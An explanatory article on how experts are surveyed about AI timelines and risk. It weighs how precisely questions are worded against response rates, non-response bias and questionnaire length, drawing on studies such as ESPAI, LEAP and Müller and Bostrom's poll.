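# Question precision and participation when experts are asked about AI

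## What it means to ask experts a precise question

Policymakers, companies and journalists often want to know what specialists expect from artificial intelligence (AI), such as when machines will match people at most jobs or how likely a disaster is. Nobody can look these things up, so researchers collect experts' judgments by a set procedure, usually as probabilities or dates. This is called elicitation, and the questions, instructions and answer formats given to the experts make up the instrument. Anyone designing an instrument has to decide how exact to make the questions and how many experts to aim for. These aims conflict because exact questions take longer to read and answer, and most experts have little time.

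### One question in two versions

In 1973 the AI researcher Donald Michie published a poll that asked sixty-seven British and American computer scientists how many years would pass before "computing exhibiting intelligence at adult human level". Müller and Bostrom (2016) reprinted his results in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* next to those of their own survey from 2012 and 2013.

A much longer version went out in April 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey of one group of AI specialists, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) sets out the wording. Panellists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Supposing that this happens, they also gave the year. AGI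 here meant a commercially available system that meets two conditions. It has to beat a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in the job. And running it may cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour. (A footnote to the same announcement gives a looser definition, top human performance on "the vast majority" of non-physical work tasks, so even here a careful reader finds two events to choose from.)

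A computer scientist could answer Michie's question quickly. A LEAP panellist has to keep the definition in mind, think about accountants as well as programmers, guess at the future price of computing, and then predict how a few hundred colleagues will vote. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) timed the panel's first three surveys. The median expert spent 44 minutes on five or six questions, or seven to nine minutes each, including written reasons. The timer stopped whenever somebody left the page, so the real figure is probably higher. The institute pays its experts $166.67 per survey. Müller and Bostrom mention no payment, and promised the people they invited four questions on AI, three on themselves, and "a few minutes".

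Short questions also leave respondents to decide what the question means, and some would rather not. Müller and Bostrom complained that in this field it is hard to write a question that neither needs a long explanation nor provokes resistance. They avoided existing terms, coined a new one, and defined it in one sentence. One expert still wrote back that they could not say what a "typical human" is, but answered after some persuasion. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, refused to answer and called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time.

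### The parts of precision

Question precision is how fully a question specifies one event, one deadline and one answer format, so that everyone answers the same question. Murphy and colleagues favor precision because, if forecasters can read a question in several ways, their forecasts differ for reasons that have nothing to do with AI, and people with opposite views can each claim afterwards to have been right.

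Most of the trouble starts with defining the event. *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up*, a guide by FutureSearch, a company that sells automated forecasts, gives the example "Will Waymo expand to London?" This could refer to a press release, a testing permit or a paying passenger, and these can be months apart. Events in AI are even harder to define. Müller and Bostrom defined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) as a machine able to handle "most human professions" at least as well as a typical person. They later admitted that they should have explained "most". It could mean most of the professions on a list, or the ones in which most people work, and a machine might manage the first long before the second. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts runs among authors at leading AI conferences and journals, also asks about HLMI. *Thousands of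 AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) gives ESPAI's definition, which requires that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is a much more demanding definition under the same name, so the two sets of dates should not be compared as answers to the same question.

A researcher can ask precisely about timing by naming a date and asking for a probability, or by naming a probability and asking for a date. Michie's poll did neither, so an answer of "in 20 years" might mean that the respondent thought the event was barely possible by then, or that they would be surprised if it had not happened by then.

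A precise question also states its conditions, which are the things respondents should take for granted. Both HLMI questions included the assumption that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Without it, one expert may give a later date to allow for a world war while another does not think of wars at all. Conditions also change how to read the answer. In the LEAP question, the year is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, so a panellist who thinks that very unlikely still names a year, and that year alone makes them look more confident that AGI will arrive by then than they are.

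The answer format is the set of answers a respondent may give. LEAP uses probabilities for events that either happen or do not. For quantities, it mostly uses quantiles. For example, a respondent might give the value they think has a 25% chance of being too high. Müller and Bostrom let respondents choose any year from 2012 to 5000 or tick a box marked "never". They had to leave the "never" answers out of their averages because "never" is not a number.

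The last part of a precise question is its resolution criteria, the written rules that settle in advance what would make the answer yes or no. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), a paper on getting AI agents to write forecasting questions, includes the agents' instructions, which required them to define all key terms and required that a source able to settle the question exist on the closing date. The paper acknowledges that question writers cannot always name the source beforehand. If the question is whether the Dalai Lama will die before a certain date, for example, his death would be widely reported. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* adds that question writers should imagine the cases that would only just count and provide a fallback in case the chosen data source stops publishing.

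### The clairvoyant

For most purposes, a question is precise if someone who knew the whole future could answer it without asking what you meant. This test comes from decision analysis, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, and the usual reference is Ronald Howard's *Decision Analysis* (1988). The psychologist Philip Tetlock popularized it among forecasters as the "clairvoyance test". *'Operationalizable' questions*, a set of guidelines for people who propose questions to researchers, quotes his examples of questions that fail, including whether the United States will decline as a world power and whether an AI will show a goal that its makers did not give it.

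Michie's question fails because the clairvoyant would need to know which adult is meant, and intelligence at what. ESPAI's HLMI question does much better, but its instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption" creates a less obvious problem. A clairvoyant with a complete record of the next hundred years would know what people built, but would still have to judge whether they could have built something they never tried to build.

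LEAP's AGI question passes the clairvoyant test because the clairvoyant only has to count votes. A future panel will judge whether some system beats nine in ten professionals at 90% of their useful tasks, and the panellists of 2026 are forecasting that judgement. This is a reasonable approach when no statistical office measures the outcome, but it invites mistakes. In an earlier LEAP question, panellists forecast how the panel would describe AI progress in 2030, as "slow", "moderate" or "rapid", and the institute reported the answers as the chance of each scenario. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that a share of votes is not a probability. The objection looks right, since someone who expects 30% of colleagues to choose "rapid" may be almost certain that the majority will choose something else.

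A question can also pass the clairvoyant test and still not capture what people want to know. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a market on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. North Korea did, but the market paid out on "no" because the rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which never came. A clairvoyant would have correctly answered "no", but that answer wouldn't have told anyone whether a missile would be launched. This problem is worse with AI, because the events that can be checked within a year or two are rarely the ones that matter most. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* calls for forecasting tournaments that keep strict scoring for short-run questions while trying new methods for long-run debates, which lack reliable ways to weigh rival claims.

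Respondents also have to read a question's rules. Murphy and colleagues dropped one question about the use of AI in school lessons because so many panellists had misunderstood it.

### The parts of participation

Participation covers who is invited, who starts, who finishes and who comes back. It begins with a list, which survey researchers call the sampling frame, and later persuasion can't bring in people who were never on it. For the 2023 edition of ESPAI, Grace and colleagues took about 21,800 names from six AI conferences and journals and ended up with 18,459 working email addresses.

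The response rate is the share of invited people who answer. In this case 2,778 people answered, or 15%. Müller and Bostrom reported 31% overall, but the rates for the four lists they wrote to ranged from 10% among members of the Greek AI association to 65% among people who had just attended conferences on general AI that the two had organised or hosted. The American Association for Public Opinion Research, which sets the standard formulas for response rates, warns in its *Standard Definitions* that the rate alone cannot show whether non-response has caused error, or how much. Non-response bias arises only when those who answer differ in their views from those who do not.

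Some people start a survey and leave before the end, which survey researchers call a break-off. According to the glossary in the *Web material accompanying The International Handbook of Survey Methodology*, researchers decide whether to count these half-finished forms, so two surveys with the same reported rate may have followed different rules. Others stay to the end but skip questions. In ESPAI, 95% finished, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it. Grace and colleagues showed each person only a random part of the questionnaire to keep it short, so most of their results rest on far fewer than 2,778 answers.

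Attrition is the loss of participants between the start and end of a survey, or from one round to the next. It matters most where researchers return to the same people, as LEAP does. The number of experts who completed a LEAP survey fell by 23% between the first and second rounds, and then by only 4%. Attrition is also the easiest loss to leave out of a report. NORC's *Response Rate Transparency in U.S. Probability Household Panels* (2024) criticises panel operators who publish only the last stage, the share of current members who filled in the latest survey. NORC runs its own panel and has a commercial interest in this criticism, but the arithmetic is sound. Suppose 20% of invited people join, 80% of those stay, and 60% of those who stay complete a given survey. The operator can advertise 60%, although only 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.6, or just under 10%, of the people invited completed the survey.

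### Three ways for answers to be good

Reliability means that people give the same answer when a researcher asks again, or asks the same thing in another way. ESPAI tests this by randomly splitting its respondents into two halves. One half says how many years it will take until an event has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened, and the other says how likely the event is within fixed numbers of years. Because the split is random, the two halves should produce roughly the same curve, so the large gap between them comes from the form of the question. Asking again later is a weaker check. When LEAP repeated a question after nine months, the answers had changed, but people may have learned something in the meantime.

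Forecasters are calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often events happen, so that about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance occur. Calibration is a property of many forecasts, so no one can judge it from a single answer about 2100. A calibrated forecaster may also know little. If seven of ten events occur, a person who gave each event 70% is perfectly calibrated, and so is a person who gave 100% to those seven and 0% to the other three, but only the second person could tell which events would happen. For the largest questions about AI, there are almost no outcomes to check forecasts against. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field's methods, treats this as the most important limit of expert surveys, since experts on AI have no track record of predicting AGI.

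Representativeness means that the respondents resemble the experts the researcher had in mind. Murphy and colleagues note that the word is contested and use it in a narrow sense. They give more weight to answers from types of people who are underrepresented among respondents, until the mix matches the original list on features such as age, continent and employer. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which worry about AI is common, made up 14% of the list and 28% of respondents, and weighting reduced their share to 12%. Weighting corrects the mix only on recorded features, so if the people of each type who find forecasting silly don't respond, it can't make up for their absence.

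Having more participants reduces the effect of random errors, which cancel out over many answers, but it does not remove bias, whether the bias comes from who answered or from wording that most readers misunderstand in the same direction.

### The formats

Researchers and campaigners have settled on six main ways of collecting expert views on AI.

- A signed statement is a fixed text that people either put their names to or leave alone. The Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety each published one in 2023.
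- A brief poll has a handful of questions and takes a few minutes. Müller and Bostrom's is the best-known example among AI experts.
- Long questionnaires go once to a large list and cover many topics, often with a random part for each person. ESPAI took a median of about 16 minutes, for which Grace and colleagues offered $50.
- A repeated panel goes back to the same people with new questions and some old ones. LEAP does this about once a month and adds prizes for accuracy.
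- In a Delphi study, panellists answer anonymously, see the group's results, and may then revise their own answers. It takes several rounds, usually with a few dozen people at most.
- Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus and Manifold Markets publish questions with resolution criteria and let anyone who registers forecast on them. They keep the score, so each user builds up a record.

### Who is an expert on AI?

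All these formats except the open platform need a list of experts, and people disagree about who belongs on it. The most common choice is researchers who publish at leading machine-learning conferences, because they are easy to find and know the technology. But Grace and colleagues, who rely on them, concede that these researchers are experts in AI research rather than in forecasting, and may know little about the non-technical factors that drive progress. They are arguably the right people to ask what machines will be able to do, but economists seem better placed to estimate how many working hours will involve AI by 2030.

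LEAP invites both, along with staff of AI companies and researchers at policy institutes. It chooses people whom policymakers would be inclined to consult, which measures standing as much as knowledge, and it also invited the honourees on *Time* magazine's lists of influential people in AI. Company staff have seen systems that the other experts have not, but they also have a stake in the answer. Employees of the leading laboratories were less likely to reply than the other people invited, making up 18% of invitations and 8% of replies.

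Superforecasters have a record of unusually accurate forecasts, but most of them earned the title on geopolitical questions, many in a tournament that US intelligence funded. Whether their skill carries over to AI in 2040 is an open question. LEAP keeps them as a separate group from the experts. So far it has found only small differences among its four kinds of expert, which would make the dispute over expert lists less important than it seems, at least for those who agree to take part.

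Müller and Bostrom's lists show how much can depend on the choice of whom to ask. They contacted Dreyfus because he had spoken at a conference on the philosophy of AI. A list of machine-learning authors would have left him out, and Müller and Bostrom would not have learned that he thought the question itself was misguided.

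## Why longer and more exact questions lose respondents, and what that does to the answers

Dreyfus told Müller and Bostrom why he would not answer their questionnaire, but most people who ignore a questionnaire give no reason. Survey researchers therefore guess at the reasons and test their guesses by sending different versions of a form to randomly chosen groups. Almost all of this work concerns patients, households and the general public, so anyone designing a survey of AI experts has to extrapolate from it.

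The simplest theory, which Eleanor Singer argued for in 2011, is that people take part when they think the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. *Surely Shorter is Better?* (Hanson, Aizpurua and colleagues, 2025) takes its account of the drawbacks from Norman Bradburn, who in 1977 traced the burden on respondents to the length of the interview, the effort it takes, how often the researchers come back and how much stress it causes. An exact question about AI adds both length and effort, because respondents have to read a definition and then think about something harder. Most trials, however, changed only the number of questions or pages and kept the difficulty the same.

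### The error from people who do not answer

Suppose a researcher wants the average answer of everyone on a list, and only some of them reply. The error in the average is

bias = (1 − response rate) × (mean of respondents − mean of non-respondents)

If 15% of experts reply, as in ESPAI, and their average is 10 points above what the others would have said, the published figure is 8.5 points too high. Doubling the response rate to 30% with the same gap still leaves an error of 7 points. The error is the gap multiplied by the share of experts who don't reply. That share is close to 1 at the response rates usual in expert surveys, so the error depends almost entirely on the gap, which the researcher can't see.

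The formula also makes the gap look fixed, when in fact it moves as more people reply. A second version avoids this by giving each person a probability of answering, which statisticians call a response propensity:

bias ≈ covariance of propensity and answer ÷ mean propensity

The covariance is positive when people who are more likely to reply also tend to give higher answers, and zero when the likelihood of replying is unrelated to the answers.

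In an invented example, 2,000 of 10,000 experts are worried about some disaster and on average give it a 40% chance. The other 8,000 say 15%, so the true mean is 20%. If 11% of the worried experts and 3.5% of the rest reply, the researcher gets 220 and 280 answers, with a combined mean of 26%. The covariance between response propensity and estimate is 0.3 points, and dividing it by the mean propensity of 0.05 gives the error of 6 points.

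Suppose the researcher tries to raise the response rate. A reminder that doubles everyone's chance of replying gives 1,000 answers, and their mean is still 26%. A payment that attracts another 5% of the unworried, and none of the worried, gives 900 answers with a mean of 21%. An invitation that emphasizes the danger might attract another 5% of the worried only, giving 600 answers with a mean of 28%, which is a worse result despite the higher response rate.

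Robert Groves, Singer and Amy Corning described this pattern in 2000 and called it leverage-saliency theory. Each feature of a survey, such as its topic, length or payment, affects some people's willingness to respond more than others' ("leverage"), and the effect also depends on how prominent ("salient") the invitation makes that feature. Hanson and colleagues apply this to length: a longer form may put some people off while others hardly notice. If the people it puts off think like everyone else, the survey only gets fewer responses. That seems doubtful with AI, because a researcher who finds the whole subject unimportant probably has less patience for a page of definitions than one who worries about it every day. People with ties to effective altruism are overrepresented among LEAP's respondents, which implies that they replied at about 2.4 times the rate of everyone else.

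There is good evidence that the response rate alone is a poor guide to non-response bias. In 2008 Groves and Emilia Peytcheva collected 59 studies designed to measure this bias, each of which had some way to learn about the people who had not answered, such as official records. According to a US National Academies report on non-response, the collection showed very little correlation between the non-response rate and the bias. In *Issues Facing the Field*, Groves, Brick and colleagues (2008) also call non-response rates poor indicators of error, although the field and the public have learned to rely on them.

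A high response rate still limits the error from nonresponse. When 90% reply, the error is at most a tenth of the gap between those who reply and those who don't. But surveys of AI experts get far lower response rates, and going from 5% to 15% only lowers that limit from 95% to 85% of the gap.

### Answering without much effort

Some people reply but don't try very hard. In 1991 the psychologist Jon Krosnick called this satisficing, a word he took from the economist Herbert Simon. It means giving an answer just good enough to get through the question. Krosnick argued that people do it more when the task is difficult and when they are less able or less motivated to do it well. Some take the first option that looks acceptable. Others tick the same box all the way down a grid, or choose "don't know" without thinking.

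Respondents asked for probabilities can save effort by giving a round number like 10% or 50%, but skimming the definitions matters more for question precision. Someone who skims a long definition of AGI will answer based on what they already took the term to mean, so the exact wording doesn't make the question more precise for them. A researcher who sees only the number can't tell that this happened.

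*Effects of Questionnaire Length on Participation and Indicators of Response Quality* (Galesic and Bosnjak, 2009) shows that people tire as they answer a questionnaire. The experiment put the thematic blocks of a web questionnaire in random order, so that the same question came early for some people and late for others. When a question came late, people answered faster, wrote less in the text boxes and gave more uniform answers in the grids. Practice might explain the speed, but it doesn't explain the shorter and more uniform answers nearly as well.

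Comparisons between whole questionnaires are less clear. In a randomised trial of a postal survey, Sahlqvist, Song and colleagues (2011, *Effect of questionnaire length, personalisation and reminder type on response rate*) found that people skipped 10% of the questions on a 24-page form and 6% on a 15-page one. Hanson and colleagues point out that the shorter form may have left out the kinds of question that people tend to skip.

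### A worked example

Satisficing and misreading distort the answers people give, while non-response bias comes from differences between the people who answer and those who don't. An invented example shows how a researcher trades one kind of error against the other when choosing between a short question and an exact one.

There are again 10,000 experts, and their mean probability for event A would be 20% if all of them answered carefully. If the researcher sends a short, vague question, a quarter of the experts answer it. They are perfectly representative, but half of them take the question to mean a broader event, to which the experts give 40% on average, so the mean answer is 30%. If the researcher instead sends a long, exact question that nobody misreads, only 5% answer it. They are more worried than the rest, and their mean is 26%.

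| | Short, vague question | Long, exact question |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 2,500 | 500 |
| Published mean | 30% | 26% |
| Error from misreading | 10 points | none |
| Error from who answered | none | 6 points |
| Sampling error | 0.5 points | 1.1 points |

Sampling error is the typical size of the error caused by the luck of who ends up in the sample. It equals the standard deviation of the answers divided by the square root of their number. With a standard deviation of 25 points, it is 25 ÷ 50 = 0.5 points for the short question and 25 ÷ 22.4 ≈ 1.1 points for the long one. Both are much smaller than the other errors. But a margin of error covers only sampling error, so the researcher could publish the short question's result as 30%, give or take one point, when the truth is 20%.

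In this case the long question is better, but that depends on the invented numbers. If the mean of the 500 is 26% and the overall mean is 20%, then the 9,500 who didn't answer have a mean of 19.7%, and the gap between the groups is 6.3 points. The long question's error is 0.95 times the gap, so it matches the short question's error of 10 points when the gap is about 10.5 points. With a larger gap, the short question is better.

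With the two camps from before, at 40% and 15%, a gap that size would mean the worried camp was six times as likely to reply as the other. In LEAP, people with ties to effective altruism were 2.4 times as likely to reply as the others. If that ratio held here, the long question's result would be off by about 4 points, though there may be larger differences among experts that nobody has recorded.

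The short question's error is 20 points times the share of respondents who misread it, so it becomes more accurate than the long question once that share falls below 30%. Adding one clause to rule out the most common misreading might be enough, and the clause would take respondents a few seconds to read.

### Trials of length

Galesic and Bosnjak also tested whether length keeps people from starting a questionnaire, by telling them it would take 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Hanson and colleagues report that this was an opt-in web survey in Croatia, and that the share who started fell from 75% at 10 minutes to 65% at 20, then only to 62% at 30.

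*Effects of questionnaire length* (Sandelin, 2022) cites several web studies in which length made no difference to participation when the invitation didn't mention it. But people can still leave once they find out how long the survey is. Hanson and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment by Ting Yan and others in which more people broke off a 25-minute web survey than a 16-minute one.

The largest collection of trials is *Methods to increase response to postal and electronic questionnaires* (Edwards, Roberts and colleagues, 2023), a review for Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence. It includes 72 randomised trials of length in postal surveys, with 84,954 people, and five in electronic surveys, with 12,325. Shorter forms multiplied the odds of a reply (the number who reply divided by the number who don't) by 1.58 in postal surveys and 1.51 in electronic ones. On these figures, if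 15% of people answer a long web form, 21% would answer a shorter one.

"Shorter" meant something different in every trial, so Woolf, Pedder and colleagues (2024), in *Silence is golden, but my measures still see*, went back to the postal trials and compared the effect with how much longer the long form was. Their result is a simple curve:

odds ratio = (length of long form ÷ length of short form)^−0.594

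Doubling a survey's length multiplies the odds of a reply by 0.66. Woolf and colleagues describe this as a loss of about a third in the response rate, which is right only when the rate is low. A 15% response rate would fall to about 10.5%, while a 60% rate would fall to 50%. Length explained only a quarter of the variation between trials, and the data are compatible with a reduction in the odds of 18% to 46%.

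The curve gives a check on the worked example, where the response rate fell from 25% to 5%. On this curve, a drop that large would take a form 22 times as long. That is about the difference in length between a two-minute poll and one of LEAP's 44-minute surveys, and well beyond what most of these trials tested. If the exact question were only three times as long, about 15% would answer it.

Other reviewers are less sure that length itself lowers response. Rolstad, Adler and Rydén, in *Response Burden and Questionnaire Length* (2011), pooled trials and also found lower response for longer forms, but concluded that such comparisons cannot separate the effect of length from that of content, because longer forms also contain other questions. They advise choosing a questionnaire by its content. According to Hanson and colleagues, only six of the 25 paper surveys in that review showed a statistically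 significant drop in response.

A form can also be too short. *Shortening a survey and using alternative forms of prenotification* mentions the idea that people see a very brief questionnaire as unimportant. One trial of 600 people in the Cochrane review is consistent with this: a double postcard halved the odds of a reply compared with a full page. For doctors, *Shortening a survey* reports that response begins to drop at about 1,000 words, which is longer than most polls about AI but much shorter than a set of fully specified forecasting questions.

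Hanson and colleagues ran the newest of these trials, one of the few to test very long forms. In 2021 they wrote to 4,000 Austrian households about the European Social Survey. Half got the full 274-question version, which the letter said would take 50 minutes, and half got a 182-question version said to take 35 minutes. Both took about ten minutes longer than promised. The response rate was 38% for the shorter form and 34% for the longer one, close to what Woolf and colleagues' curve predicts.

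Otherwise the two groups hardly differed. People broke off equally often, skipped about three of the 121 questions that both versions shared, and spread their answers equally widely over the scales. Both groups also overrepresented Austrian citizens, who made up 94% of each group but 83% of the population. Cutting a third of the questions raised the response rate by four percentage points but did not reduce this overrepresentation. Both versions were long, though, so the trial can't show what effect a ten-minute form would have had.

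Some trials found that longer questionnaires lost hardly any more respondents than shorter ones. *Impact of Length or Relevance of Questionnaires on Attrition in Online Trials* randomly gave people 10, 23 or 34 extra questions, and the longer sets reduced follow-up by at most about 2%. *The effect of postal questionnaire burden on response rate and answer patterns* followed about 12,000 survivors of intensive care. One group got a four-page form about their health, and the other got the same form plus four pages about anxiety, depression and trauma. The response rate was 40.3% for the short pack and 38.6% for the long one.

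On the four pages that both groups filled in, people with the long pack reported worse health. They reported more anxiety and depression, and fewer of them had no trouble moving around (37%, against 41% in the other group). Perhaps the questions about trauma drew replies from people who were doing badly, as leverage-saliency theory would suggest, or perhaps the thicker pack put people in a gloomier mood. The response rates differed by less than two points, so comparing them alone would not have revealed the difference in reported health.

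None of the people in these trials were AI researchers, so any claim that a shorter form would bring in more of them is an extrapolation. Doctors are probably the nearest comparison, as busy professionals who get many such requests. *Reducing questionnaire length did not improve physician response rate* (2014) reports a postal survey about end-of-life decisions in which 500 medical specialists got four double pages and another 500 got two. Halving the form did not improve the response rate. Experts may decide by the topic and the sender before they look at the length. If so, exact questions would lose fewer respondents than the Cochrane average implies.

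### Payment and reminders

Paying people raises response rates more than shortening the questionnaire does. In the Cochrane review, payment multiplied the odds of a reply by 1.86 in postal surveys (111 trials) and by 1.88 in electronic ones (five trials). For a web survey with a 15% response rate, that would mean a rise to about 25%. If the effects of payment and length multiply, which is a guess, paying people makes up for a form three times as long. The amount seems to matter less than whether researchers pay at all, since a larger sum multiplied the odds by only 1.24 compared with a smaller one.

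In postal surveys, it also helps to send the money with the questionnaire instead of promising it for a completed one (1.53). The review found no clear benefit from this in electronic surveys, but it had only three trials, with 1,401 people in total. ESPAI's $50 and LEAP's fee per survey are generous compared with the five-euro note in the Austrian envelopes, but probably not compared with a machine-learning researcher's hourly pay.

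Reminders and advance notice have a somewhat smaller effect. In postal surveys, following up people who hadn't replied multiplied the odds of a response by 1.33, although Edwards and colleagues found statistical signs that these trials were a biased selection. Writing to people beforehand multiplied the odds by 1.36.

These methods attract different people, which the review can't show because it counts replies. Making a questionnaire more interesting multiplied the odds of a reply by 1.73 in postal surveys and 1.85 in the one electronic trial, about as much as money did. But it does so by attracting people who care about the subject, and in a survey on AI risk they may well have the highest or lowest estimates. Money should appeal more to people who don't care much. In the experiment that came with leverage-saliency theory, a cash payment had less effect on people who were active in their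 communities, because they were already inclined to reply. A researcher who wants a representative answer should therefore spend on payments before spending on an exciting invitation.

Another approach is to divide up the questions. Random question assignment, which ESPAI uses, keeps each person's form short, but when the European Values Study tried it in 2017, the response was about the same as for the full questionnaire. Andy Peytchev and others found that when a 30-minute survey was split into two 15-minute parts, fewer people completed both parts than completed the single long survey. Hanson and colleagues, who report both results, also note that nobody can compare answers to two questions if different people answered them.

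### Harder questions

Trials that make questions harder, rather than just adding more, are much rarer. In *Willingness to Say?* (2023), Cavaillé, Chen and colleagues randomly assigned about 4,400 Americans to different ways of expressing their views on ten policies, such as gun control and a border wall. Some used an ordinary scale from strong opposition to strong support, and some of these were also asked how important the issue was to them. Others got 100 credits to use on votes for or against the policies. One vote on a policy took one credit and three votes took nine, so respondents couldn't register strong views on everything.

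Cavaillé and colleagues report that the harder format lost 16% of respondents (about 15%, going by their sample sizes), compared with 9% for the ordinary scales. They can't say how much of the loss came from the difficulty, because the harder format also required people to watch an explanatory video and switch between websites. Older people were slightly more likely to drop out, but education made no detectable difference.

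Cavaillé and colleagues then checked which answers better predicted what people did. Answers given with credits better predicted who would donate to a campaign group, while answers on the ordinary scales better predicted who had voted. They suggest that loyal partisans tick the extreme answer on every issue when they can, which doesn't reveal their priorities but is quite informative about whether they vote. The evidence is thin, since on donations even the best models had a squared error of about 0.25 for every format, the same as predicting a 50% chance every time.

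In four postal trials in the Cochrane review, asking people to write answers in their own words more than halved the odds of a reply, compared with letting them choose from a list. LEAP asks its panellists for written reasons, and these trials suggest that this request may lose it more respondents than its definitions do.

### Saving effort where it does least harm

Woolf and colleagues studied length because of a practical trade-off. A medical trial with £50,000 to spend could pay a nurse to assess 1,000 patients at £50 each, or post a short questionnaire to 10,000 at £5 each. They show that the cheap measure is better value as long as it increases the variance by a smaller proportion than the exact measure increases the cost. This assumes that the cheap measure is noisy but not biased. In the worked example, the half of the experts who misread the short question all erred in the same direction,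 so the rule doesn't apply to them, and asking ten times as many experts wouldn't have removed the bias.

Respondents could often tick a band instead of working out an exact percentage, with little loss of information. If people are spread evenly along a scale from 0 to 99, asking only which half they are in removes 75% of the variance that would remain if the researcher put everyone at the midpoint. Asking which of five equal bands they are in removes 96%. Bands work poorly when the answers bunch together. If the answers have a standard deviation of only 5 points, five equal bands remove just 16% of the variance, because almost everybody falls in the same one. For a disaster that most experts think very unlikely, the bands would have to be much narrower at the low end.

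The description of the event itself is harder to shorten safely. Woolf and colleagues' best example is a 1990s stroke trial that followed 19,435 patients with two simple questions about their recovery and got answers for 99% of them. The two questions matched the longer disability scales that doctors normally used reasonably well. Woolf and colleagues recommend short measures only after someone has checked them in this way.

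A researcher could do the same for a question about AI by asking a couple of hundred experts the short version first and the exact version afterwards. In the worked example, this would have easily exposed the ten-point error, since the sampling error of the difference would be at most 2.5 points. To learn about the people who don't reply, the researcher could send them a single question later. The survey of doctors did something close to this by sending a form of one double page to everyone who hadn't answered after three months and one reminder. The total response was 64%, so more than a third of the eligible doctors never replied to any version.

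## Who answers large questionnaires on AI

AI Impacts gave AI researchers much the same questionnaire, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, and in 2023 it also looked up some of the people who had not replied. ESPAI is therefore the best source on who answers large questionnaires on AI. Critics suspect that its best-known result, a median 5% chance that advanced AI causes human extinction or something similarly bad, comes mostly from who chose to answer.

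The latest full ESPAI results seem to be from 2023, and Grace and colleagues published them in a journal in October 2025. AI Impacts promised the 2024 results "soon" in its *FAQ* on the survey's methods. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, also wrote in July 2025 that they should be out soon, in reply to a forum post asking for newer surveys, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025).

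### Recruiting the respondents

In 2023 the researchers invited everyone they could reach who had published the year before at five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. In 2022 they had invited only a random half of the NeurIPS and ICML authors, because they were sharing the addresses with another survey. The longer list raised the number of respondents from 738 to 2,778 and hardly changed the answers. The dates given for HLMI differed by about three months between respondents from the two original conferences and those from the new venues.

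Anyone can check who belongs on a list based on publication venues, but the choice of venues also excludes people who publish only elsewhere. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, criticizes ESPAI in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* for leaving out FAccT and AIES, the main conferences on AI and ethics.

The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, so that people's opinions about risk would not affect whether they replied. Recipients could still have guessed the connection, since the emails carried some of the researchers' names and affiliations and linked to earlier editions. By contrast, Müller and Bostrom's earlier letter said that the answers would go into Bostrom's next book, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*. It also urged people to reply "even (or especially) if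 you think this exercise is futile or misguided", but Dreyfus still did not take part.

Grace and colleagues first offered $50 to about 1,000 people and nothing to another 1,000. The group offered payment replied at a substantially higher rate, so the researchers then offered $50 to everyone, including the unpaid group. Most people received an announcement, then the invitation, then four reminders over the next eight days.

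The reminders probably raised the response rate substantially. In 2022 Grace sent small batches of invitations with different logos, and AI Impacts reports that 8–9% replied whichever logo she used, compared with about 17% after several reminders. This doubling is a much larger effect than the Cochrane review found for follow-ups to postal surveys. However, Grace was changing other things at the same time and warns that this was not a careful experiment.

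The table shows where the 2023 survey lost people.

| Stage | People | Share of working addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Working email address | 18,459 | 100% |
| Opened the form | 3,270 | 18% |
| Answered at least one question | 2,778 | 15% |
| Finished | 2,650 | 14% |

Of the people with a working address, 82% never opened the form, so the wording of the questions can't have put them off unless they remembered it from an earlier year. Among those who opened it, 492 left without answering anything, and hardly anyone gave up after that. This fits the suspicion from the trial with doctors that busy experts decide whether to take part based on the topic and the sender. It also suggests that exact definitions deterred few people from completing ESPAI, at least in a 15-minute form.

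### Giving each person part of the form

ESPAI assigns questions at random, and most go to between 5% and 50% of respondents. The 2023 survey covered 39 tasks, from folding laundry to solving a famous open problem in mathematics, and asked for three pairs, each a year and a probability, per task. Answering for every task would have meant giving 117 pairs. Each respondent got four tasks, or 12 pairs, and each task still received around 250 estimates.

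Assigning questions to respondents at random leaves room for long wording. The laundry question specifies doing the task as well and as fast as the median clothing store employee, and the question on sorting lists comes with a paragraph of context and references. Before the survey, the researchers had test respondents think aloud while answering, to find out how they understood the questions. Random assignment also lets the researchers give different people different wordings of a question, so nobody sees two versions and tries to answer them consistently.

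Putting each question to a random sample of the respondents adds only modest sampling error. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, the typical error is 1.6 points with 250 answers and would have been 0.5 with all 2,778. Because the sample is random, the draw itself adds no bias.

A less visible drawback of giving each respondent only some of the questions is that no one's views are recorded in full. If two questions each go to a random quarter of respondents, only one person in 16 answers both, which in ESPAI means about 170 people. Nobody answers two versions of the same question. ESPAI asked about extinction in three ways, so its results can show that one group answered differently from another, but not how many individuals would have changed their answer if asked another way.

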